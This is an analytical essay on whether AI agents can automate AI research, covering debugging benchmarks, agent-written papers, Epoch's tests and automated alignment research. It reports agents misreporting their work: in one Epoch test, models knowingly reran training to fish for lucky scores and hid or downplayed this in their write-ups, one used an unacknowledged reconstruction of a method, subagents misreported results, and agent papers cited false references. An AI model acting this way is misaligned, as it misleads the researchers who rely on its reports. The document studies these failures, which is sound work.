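OpenAI has kept a related test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Each bug took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. In April, OpenAI reported a median score of 50.5 percent for GPT-5.5. By September, it had measured 78.05 percent for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41.

None of these models had spent months debugging OpenAI's experiments. If the fixes were not in the training data, the models improved because they were better in general at searching code and weighing evidence, while the records they worked from were much the same. This strongly supports the view that a frozen model with good records is enough. The insiders had needed hours or days for each bug, so the 32 bugs were not trivial cases where the fault is stated in the log.

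Nine bugs remain, and OpenAI says Astra is still below its indicative threshold for "High" capability, which it defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.5 succeeded less reliably on bugs that had taken researchers longer, even though OpenAI counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation. Slow bugs may depend on unwritten history, but they may also simply require more steps, each of which could go wrong.

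The test leaves out noticing that something is wrong, because someone had already seen that each experiment was broken and collected the relevant files. In ordinary research this may be the hardest step, since a bug can lower a score slightly without producing an error message. OpenAI included six tasks that come closer to testing this, in which the model must rediscover bad behaviour or a faulty training environment without knowing what to look for, but it gives no separate score for them.

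An agent can also lose local knowledge that it gained itself, as Claude Code did with Patel's optimisation. OpenAI says that summaries of long debugging sessions can leave out why a fix failed. Astra can now keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for old test results.

Users' reports are more favorable than the test scores. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on its own projects. It reports that Astra monitored its own training runs, read the logs, fixed the problems it found and started again, which it compares to the work of a junior engineer. It puts the cost at about $100 for two days, against $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. But many of these were new projects that the agents had largely built themselves, so they had little older history to miss. The projects are good evidence of general debugging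 skill, but much weaker evidence of how well the agents would do in a lab with ten years of old code.

Local knowledge seems to give insiders a large advantage in debugging recurring faults, such as an unreliable machine or a setting that someone changed last week. A model can read nearly all of this knowledge if the lab records failures and failed fixes as carefully as Meta's engineers did. On the hardest faults, the insiders' advantage looks smaller and depends more on general diagnostic skill, since OpenAI's own teams needed over a day for them. Giving the same files to an experienced engineer from another lab would help show whether the nine bugs Astra did not solve depend on knowledge missing from the records.

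## Designing experiments and interpreting results

The bugs in OpenAI's tests came from experiments that someone already knew were broken. Researchers have to prevent such problems when they design an experiment, and notice them without being told that something is wrong when they interpret the results.

Designing an experiment includes choosing the data, the baselines (existing methods to compare a new one against) and the number of runs. One run is rarely enough, because training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of σ, and a new method truly improves them by d. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a common approximation is

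runs of each method ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ d)²

If the standard deviation between runs is one point, a researcher needs 16 runs of each method to detect an improvement of one point, and 64 to detect an improvement of half a point. With only one run of each, a method that is truly one point better will score lower about a quarter of the time.

Even with enough runs, a disappointing score can have several causes. The method might not work, a bug might have stopped the code from applying it, or the test data might be too easy for any method to stand out. A lab can write down how noisy its benchmarks are, as Hugging Face did with SIQA, but guidance on when to doubt a result is harder to write because the reasons differ between experiments.

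### Two unpublished papers

The most detailed evidence on both tasks comes from the "shadow evaluation" by Kirgis and colleagues. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the question.

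Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper was about whether developers can measure a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples in their context. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed without lowering accuracy.

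Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for AI chips, and access to the web. It could start subagents (copies of a model with a fresh context), one of which was assigned to review the finished paper. Three outside AI tools also offered reviews. The authors set the questions without hinting at promising approaches. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

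David Africa, who co-wrote the Personas paper, gave a score of 2 out of 6 (reject) to the agent's version. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the TabPFN paper, gave the other agent 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the Personas work. Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30 percent.

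Most of the collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical faults themselves. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to tell a better story. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

### How the TabPFN agent reached its conclusion

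The agent began with its most ambitious idea, which was to look for warning signs inside the model, such as changes in its attention to the examples. Testing this required data that had changed in a known way, so the agent altered real tables from OpenML, a public collection. One alteration moved every label to the next category, which changed the correct answers but left the inputs the same.

The agent tried six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never fundamentally changed direction again. It decided to write a paper arguing that nothing inside the model gives a useful warning.

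The draft then went through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a weak reject. The agent's own reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that the model's internals offered no advantage. The agent usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than looking for a better signal. It was able to check results closely. When a test on another tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent went back over the statistics and found an error. But that check left in place a negative conclusion that the evidence was too thin to support.

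It said it was finished with three and a half hours left. After the extension, it submitted a final version two hours early, with 59 percent of its model credits unspent.

The agent inferred a general impossibility from a few failed signals, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had also proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent used real changes only in its final experiments, too late to rethink the work.

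### Missing experience or missing judgement

Part of Nguyen's review is evidence that experience matters. Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent tried don't work, and knew this from working in the field. The agent's narrow finding was therefore correct, and a short conversation with Nguyen could have saved it most of those 14 hours. But Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's general claim, and a careful researcher from another field could have raised the same objection.

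Most of the authors' other objections don't depend on having worked on the project either.

| Objection to the agent's paper | What would probably have prevented the problem |
|---|---|
| TabPFN: too few datasets with real changes | General judgement |
| TabPFN: the simpler alarm mostly repeats earlier methods | Closer reading of published work |
| TabPFN: the agent rewrote a rival method whose code was public | A search, or general judgement |
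| Personas: the agent picked the traits by hand, with no clear reason for choosing them | General judgement, or knowledge of personality research |
| Personas: the agent trained on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | General judgement |
| Personas: the small training sets failed to bring out the harmful behaviour the agent wanted to study | Experience of producing that behaviour |

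Only the last of these clearly calls for practice. The behaviours were reward hacking, in which a model games its test, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave more broadly. Africa describes them as "finicky to elicit". Someone who has elicited them could write down the settings that worked, but researchers often learn finicky procedures from a colleague or by trial and error.

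The AI reviews also suggest that inexperience was not the agents' main problem. The reviewing subagent saw only the finished PDF, yet it raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues, including those to the hand-picked traits and the word counting. The agents received these criticisms but didn't act on them, partly because the reviews listed serious faults alongside minor ones. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues warn that the AI reviewers might reject good papers too. That is a good reason to distrust the verdicts, but it doesn't explain why the specific criticisms matched.

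Someone who thinks learning on the job matters can point out that the agents started from ideas much like the authors' own, and that the difference arose over months in which the authors could learn from what had failed. The study also cites an Epoch AI test in which models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even with a scratchpad for recording lessons. The models failed to learn from practice, but a longer memory would not obviously have helped, because they already had somewhere to keep their lessons.

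A fault in the scaffold provides a rough test of how much accumulated context mattered. It crashed the TabPFN session 14 times and the Personas session five times, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers saw no difference between the two runs in paper quality or types of failure. This is weak evidence, though, because the questions were different and the TabPFN paper scored a point lower.

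The experiment had no human newcomer for comparison. A skilled researcher from a neighbouring field might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in six days, since the authors took much longer and used far more computing time. The low scores alone therefore don't show that the agents had poor judgement. Their decision to stop early with most of the money unspent and their readiness to claim more than they had shown are better evidence, because a shortage of time doesn't explain either.

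*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) describes a broader test of background material. Automated systems received research context comparable to that of the people who wrote 152 papers, all chosen for talks at ICLR, another leading conference. In 456 attempts, the systems often failed to reach the key decisions those people had made. A different decision is not necessarily a worse one, so this is weaker evidence than an expert's review would be, but it still counts against the idea that the right reading material will lead a model to the choices an experienced researcher would make.

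### Which failures better context could repair

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures in the logs: poor judgement about what is good enough to publish, uncreative responses to design flaws, persisting with dead ends, a poor sense of the available time and money, and drifting from instructions.

Drifting from instructions looks like the failure that better context could fix most easily. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. Both agents broke the nine-page limit, and one never used the paid review it had been told to get. They had acknowledged such rules at first, then lost track of them as the scaffold compressed their context. A scaffold could repeat the rules to the model at every step.

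The researchers tried this when they repeated the TabPFN run with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sol read a file of instructions on every turn. Whenever it stopped early, a loop gave it a new review of its paper and restarted it. Unlike the earlier run, this one used the whole $3,000, but it did so in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Sol spent most of the money trying different ideas, so it had little left to test the chosen one at scale. The experiments were again too weak, and the paper made no new contribution. Sol did find and use a dataset with real changes, which was a clear improvement on Opus.

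The agents often used subagents for other work, but they rarely used one to start over, even though a new subagent would have known nothing of the failed approaches. Information was therefore not the main obstacle to abandoning a dead end. The task may have discouraged them from starting over, because it required a paper and did not let them report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

The sample is very small, with two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. The models are several releases old. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

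### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested newer models in October 2026 on 11 tasks taken from its own work. The Epoch Automation Reports cover graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models received its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new hire. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against its standards for employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

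In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 percent. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so this score does not mean that AI can do two thirds of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the submissions if a person had made it. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

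In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer, and it mistakenly reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. If a model would answer 80 percent of the questions correctly with enough tokens, cutting off 22 percent of its runs at random and counting them as wrong would lower its score to about 62 percent.

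A note listing how many tokens each model needs would have prevented this error, but not similar ones. When a fifth of the runs return nothing, a researcher in any lab should look at a few of them before proposing an explanation.

Fable 5.1 showed a different weakness in the graphic design task. Epoch gave it many examples of the house style, but it produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. This fits Patel's view better, since a new designer would usually learn a house style from examples and a few corrections. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

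In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, Hong (2026) again found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than its predecessor. If the tasks and grading were comparable, Fable's gain in under six weeks came from a better model given the same type of briefing, not from anything learned on the job at Epoch.

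In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Epoch could help with some of this by telling a model which ideas Epoch has already tried and what its readers most want to know, and by using a scaffold that requires a second attempt. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, and a second attempt will help little if a model can't tell which of its drafts is better.

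Epoch compared the models with its standard for employees, not with a new hire's first attempt at the same tasks. A new hire with the same briefing would probably fall short at first too, but would then get comments and try again. The test did not allow the models to do this.

### Weak experiments in 117 papers

Neither of these tests could cover many projects, because expert grading takes so long. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more topics and less guidance. Three coding agents each attempted 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. The agents were Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

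An AI reviewer that read only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR. But this reviewer was a poor judge of quality, because it scored accepted and rejected ICLR papers only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had scored the accepted ones 1.52 points higher. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points when other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. The researchers then checked the papers themselves and judged that none would be accepted at a top venue.

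| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited to support the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work that departs from the agent's own plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

An experiment counted as too limited if, for example, it used one small dataset where readers would expect several, or a single run where results vary by chance. About half of all the papers had this problem, even though the agents had short written guidelines for planning baselines, statistical tests and other checks. A lack of local knowledge can't explain it, because the topics were public and the agents were not joining an existing project. Weak tests in this setting are close to what Kapoor and Narayanan's view predicts.

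More computing power did not help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it used much faster hardware to repeat the topics that needed AI chips. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. In those cases, they had found the relevant information but did not use it when designing the experiment.

The large differences between agents show that frozen weights do not make these errors unavoidable. All three agents had the same guidelines, but Codex rarely reported anything its files did not support. It was more reliable partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with Kimi Code's 13, and often presented its work as a small pilot study.

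### Whether better scaffolds would remove these errors

The software around the model, called the scaffold, may cause some of these failures. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argued that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough all depend heavily on the scaffold. Before the runs, the study's collaborators considered whether a stronger scaffold could prevent a failure to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. Zhang and colleagues call for both better agents and better scaffolds.

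*AutoResearch* (2026) gives some support to this reply. It describes a system that can diagnose unreliable measurements and decide whether to continue, revise or stop an experiment. In a project on matching different types of data, such as images and text, the system had 5 recorded problems, compared with 11 to 27 for other automated research systems. The system's own developers made this comparison, and a project with few recorded problems may still fail to answer an important question.

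Software could catch some of the errors. A scaffold could compare every number in a paper with the logs, which would expose most invented results. It could also withhold a score when many runs return nothing, or calculate how many runs a comparison needs. It is much harder to write a rule for when six failed ideas justify giving up. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold using the logs of the pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems.

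If better scaffolds did fix these errors, that would also count against the need to learn on the job, because rules about sample sizes and missing answers would work equally well in every lab and nobody would have to rediscover them.

Recent results from political science suggest that models are already good at the first stage of design. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. AI graders and doctoral students compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs only 9 percent of the time, but they usually preferred those of frontier models released in 2026. Hall and Myers also cite an October analysis by P-Zero, according to which models have better taste in AI experiments than human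 experts.

These findings are compatible with the shadow evaluations. The models in Hall and Myers's test only had to write a proposal, while the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong after disappointing first results, when they had to decide whether the idea or the test was at fault. A benchmark could measure how well models make that decision with less effort than a six-day project, by giving models and skilled newcomers the same failed experiment, with all its records, and grading what each would do next.

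## Choosing what to work on

Choosing what to work on includes deciding what to run after an experiment fails, which methods are worth trying, and, for a lab's managers, which research programmes will get people and chips for the next year. These decisions differ in how soon anyone learns whether they were right and in how much they depend on facts known only inside the lab.

| Decision | Example | Rough wait for a result | Private information that could change the answer |
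|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiment to run next | Repeat the learning-rate test at a lower peak rate | Minutes to days | Results of recent runs; how noisy each benchmark is |
| Which method to try | Replace cosine decay with WSD | Days to months, if it has to work at full scale | Unpublished failures; small-scale gains that vanished in large models |
| Which research programme to fund | Put ten people on continual learning for a year | A year or more | Budgets, future chips, staff, results of the largest runs |

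Unpublished failures can matter a great deal when choosing a method. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher who has read only the published papers gives a method a 30 percent chance of helping. The lab's log shows that two close variants failed. If each variant would fail 40 percent of the time when the method is sound and 95 percent of the time when it isn't, the chance falls to

0.3 × 0.4² ÷ (0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.95²) ≈ 7 percent

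A newcomer could make this correction after reading two lines of the log, and so could a frozen model. Lessons from the largest training runs are harder to pass on, because a lab does only a few of them and they usually differ in many ways.

### Which experiment to run next

On machine learning problems with a clear score, the best model now chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight new problems that resemble work at frontier labs. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, wrote the code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a common AI chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

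The measure of taste is how much computing the model saves:

compute multiplier = computing the expert used ÷ computing the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match in about 17 hours of computing what an expert achieved in 40. Its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of frontier models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but their final scores are doubling only about every 15 months. Newer models may be reaching good results sooner without reaching much better ones.

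The problems were new to both the experts and the models, so this test comes close to comparing a frozen model with skilled newcomers, which most other tests don't do. The model won without any experience of a particular lab, but someone who had worked on one of the problems for a year might still have beaten it. The P-Zero analysis that Hall and Myers cite gives the same three-month doubling time and is probably the same study, so it should not count as separate support.

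*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI agents choose what to do next in biology research, using 20 decisions from the private archives of drug discovery and genomics labs. For each decision, the agent gets the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Biologists checked every task, and the grading uses 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met just over 40 percent of the criteria.

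The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Such a hint might give an agent information about the lab's priorities or draw its attention to a clue it had already read. A lab could write down its priorities, but picking out the important clue takes judgement. The score somewhat understates the agents' ability because a different experiment might have been as good as the lab's, and because the team made tasks harder if an AI solver passed them easily.

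The evidence suggests that choosing what to work on depends mainly on general judgement. Models seem to have enough of it when each experiment returns a score, but not when they also have to decide what counts as success. For example, in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests.

### Finding a new training method

Testing whether a model can find a good method is difficult because it may remember the answer from its training data. Epoch AI's InnovationEval therefore uses a recent paper that the tested models had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents' attempts to match SDPO's gains with a technique of their own.

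Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access. They had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

Neither found anything comparable to SDPO. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gains. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

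Both agents still reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the new mechanisms and described the mechanisms in detail, even though they had little effect.

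A lab that relied on such reports to choose its methods would need people to check every result. The agents knew what the reruns were doing, so a lack of local knowledge doesn't explain the problem.

Epoch got an unplanned chance to separate choosing a method from carrying it out when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out as it was finishing the study. Both models showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. A researcher who remembered that the method had worked for others would have had good reason to suspect their own code first. Fable 5 also fell short of SDPO's published score when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

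So even a model that knew which method to choose could not fully reproduce the method's gains. This may be partly because the paper leaves out practical details that its authors could have supplied. But giving up on a method that is known to work looks more like poor judgement.

These early results depend on a single target. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it worked well enough to publish. Many research teams given 3,000 GPU hours to look for a new training method would find nothing. Epoch compared the agents with a finished paper rather than with people given the same starting code and budget, so the 15 percent figure does not show how far the agents were behind a skilled newcomer. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test more widely, and think recent models do far better on it than models would have a year ago.

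### Predicting which idea will work

Models seem much better at choosing between ideas that people have already developed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

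One team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and added an agent that searched for related papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the agent could retrieve only papers from before that date. For comparison, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. These researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction, and 68 percent of them had published on their topic.

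| Who made the prediction | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system, full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The comparison with people covered only 45 pairs of ideas. The system got 29 right, against 22 for the experts' vote and 27 for the best experts. But the system was scored more strictly, because the researchers asked it about each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and marked it wrong if its answer changed.

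The unpublished ideas are the most realistic test, since nobody could have read about them. Experts spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system was right on only 21 of 33 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The result on the full test set is much more reliable.

Most of the system's skill came from training on past results. Before that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and other frontier models of the time were not good at the task even when given the same retrieved papers. In one experiment on 600 pairs, summaries of whole papers raised GPT-4.1's score from 42 to 53 percent, but abstracts alone lowered it to 39 percent. An abstract leaves out most of the detailed comparisons that show why one method beat another, and a lab that keeps only short summaries of its experiments may have the same problem.

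In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, the best small model predicted 77.1 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. The best version scored 67.5 percent on Wen's pairs without further training.

These models did much worse outside language research. On problems such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version scored above 49.1 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46 percent. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent, because a model has to pick the right idea whichever of the two is shown first. One version also began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions had no dates. So some of what these models learn is specific to a field, and some may be a shortcut.

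Both studies suggest that a model can acquire part of a researcher's judgement without working in a lab. The model's weights had to change, but developers could make those changes before anyone used the model.

Even an imperfect predictor could save a lab a lot of work. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a filter keeps 77 percent of the good ideas and 23 percent of the bad ones. The share of good ideas among those that remain is

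0.05 × 0.77 ÷ (0.05 × 0.77 + 0.95 × 0.23) ≈ 15 percent

The lab would then need to test about 7 ideas to find one that works, instead of 20. At 103 hours per idea, that would take roughly 700 hours rather than 2,100. However, the lab would also throw away nearly a quarter of its good ideas. Choosing between two published methods is also not quite the same as filtering a list of new ones.

Published papers are also a skewed sample, since most failures go unpublished and few researchers can afford to test a method on a very large model. A frontier lab would have to add its own experiments to the predictor's training data to cover what matters most to it.

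### Many cheap trials in place of good choices

A lab has less need to choose well if it can try nearly everything, which is the core of Patel's case that search may be enough. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovers:

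share recovered = (strong model after training − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked another five days, sharing their findings on a forum and sending each idea to a server for scoring. They recovered 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

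Each copy started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70 percent. These few words of human direction helped a lot, but they drew on general knowledge of the field, not on anything private to Anthropic.

Anthropic suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. The results support this for the problem the agents were working on, but less so on other problems. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it recovered 94 percent, and partly on coding, where it recovered 47 percent. The second-best method made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

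Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may not mean much. But only an experienced insider would know about a result like this. A model could read that the method failed on Sonnet 4, but choosing the next candidate well also requires knowing why it failed, and a single failure rarely shows that.

The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared search with human ideas more directly. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip, so the agents could score roughly 150 methods.

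Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They also point out that taking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

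They then separately tested how much the choice of direction mattered. In 30 new runs, the agent started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others it chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, each trial took only half an hour, so an agent could quickly abandon a poor starting point. The first choice would matter much more if each trial took a month. Chen and colleagues expect the harder alignment problems to need such long runs, and suggest training models to predict results, as Wen's team did.

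The agents relied heavily on written results. When the researchers removed the forum in one run on flattery, the agents achieved 17 percent of the possible improvement, down from 23 percent. The agents had built up their own local knowledge of what had failed and passed it on in text.

Search also worked better on a large model this time. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced these figures, which covered only the ten behaviours, so the two versions may differ more in ordinary use.

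Karpathy went furthest in testing many ideas instead of selecting among them. In March 2026 he set up autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the score improves. Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes. About 20 of them helped and could be combined, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2's performance by about 11 percent. Karpathy had not found these changes when he worked on the code by hand.

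Only one change in 35 worked, and the method still took little compute, though it would take a lot on larger models. Hugging Face's standard trial takes 288 GPU hours, so 700 attempts of that size would take about 200,000 GPU hours, nearly three quarters of the compute used in SmolLM3's main training run.

The changes were also modest, such as new settings for the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights). Some just changed the random seed, which improves a result only by luck. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet groundbreaking research, and he found the agents timid with open-ended ideas.

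### The apple-picking argument

The economist Tom Cunningham compares this kind of progress to picking apples. Agents quickly collect the improvements within their reach, and further searching yields less and less. As of March 2026, he estimated very loosely that agents could advance an optimization problem by about a month of professional effort before stalling. Even if one agent were as good as one person, two agents would not be as good as two people, because both agents would go after the same improvements.

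A simple model shows how fast the gains can run out. Suppose an agent can reach N improvements and each trial has a small chance p of finding any particular one. After n trials it will have found about

N × (1 − e^(−pn))

If 25 improvements were within reach and the first 700 trials found 20 of them, the next 700 would find about 4 more, and the 700 after that fewer than one. If 500 were within reach, the second batch would find almost as many as the first. The argument therefore depends on how many improvements are within reach. The 700 trials and 20 improvements are Karpathy's figures, and the others are invented.

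Cunningham concludes that a lab should spend on agents first and return to people once the agents' gains slow down. A new model can find improvements that were too hard for earlier models, and a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find. For example, someone who invents a new optimizer gives agents new settings to tune.

He takes some of his evidence from a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. People contributed the Muon optimizer, which cut the time by 21 percent and which several large models have since adopted. Two changes credited to AI agents saved about 1 percent each, one by replacing slow code with a faster library call and the other by combining two operations on the chip. But people added Muon when a run took half an hour. They had cut that to less than two minutes before the agents made their changes, so the agents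 had few improvements left to find. Kirgis and colleagues also list a later automated search by Prime Intellect that beat its human baseline in the same contest.

The argument holds best for one model working on one problem. Labs now get a better model every few months, and Sherburn's results suggest that newer models choose their experiments more efficiently. If new models make further improvements possible faster than agents find them, a lab might never see progress stall. A direct test would be to let an older model search until it stalls, then give a newer model the same code and log of failures. Any further gains would show that the older model had lacked ability, since neither the records nor the problem had changed.

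The best way to choose a method depends mostly on how long each trial takes. Plain search can replace much of a researcher's selection when trials take minutes and the score is reliable, but if they take weeks, somebody has to rule out most candidates beforehand. Wen's results suggest that a model can learn part of that skill from public papers, while Anthropic's failure on Sonnet 4 shows why a lab's private results at large scale remain valuable. A lab can write those results down, but there may be too few of them to reveal a pattern.

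### Which research programme to fund

People chose the problem in each of these experiments. Karpathy set the goal for autoresearch, and Anthropic picked a problem that was unusually easy to score. Chen and colleagues chose the ten kinds of bad behaviour to work on. They note that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

The closest test of whether models can choose good questions comes from political science. Hall and Myers had graders compare models' proposals with James Snyder's papers on design and on which would teach them more about an important question, assuming nobody knew the answer. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 percent of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won half of those on choice of question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder's papers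 on choice of question.

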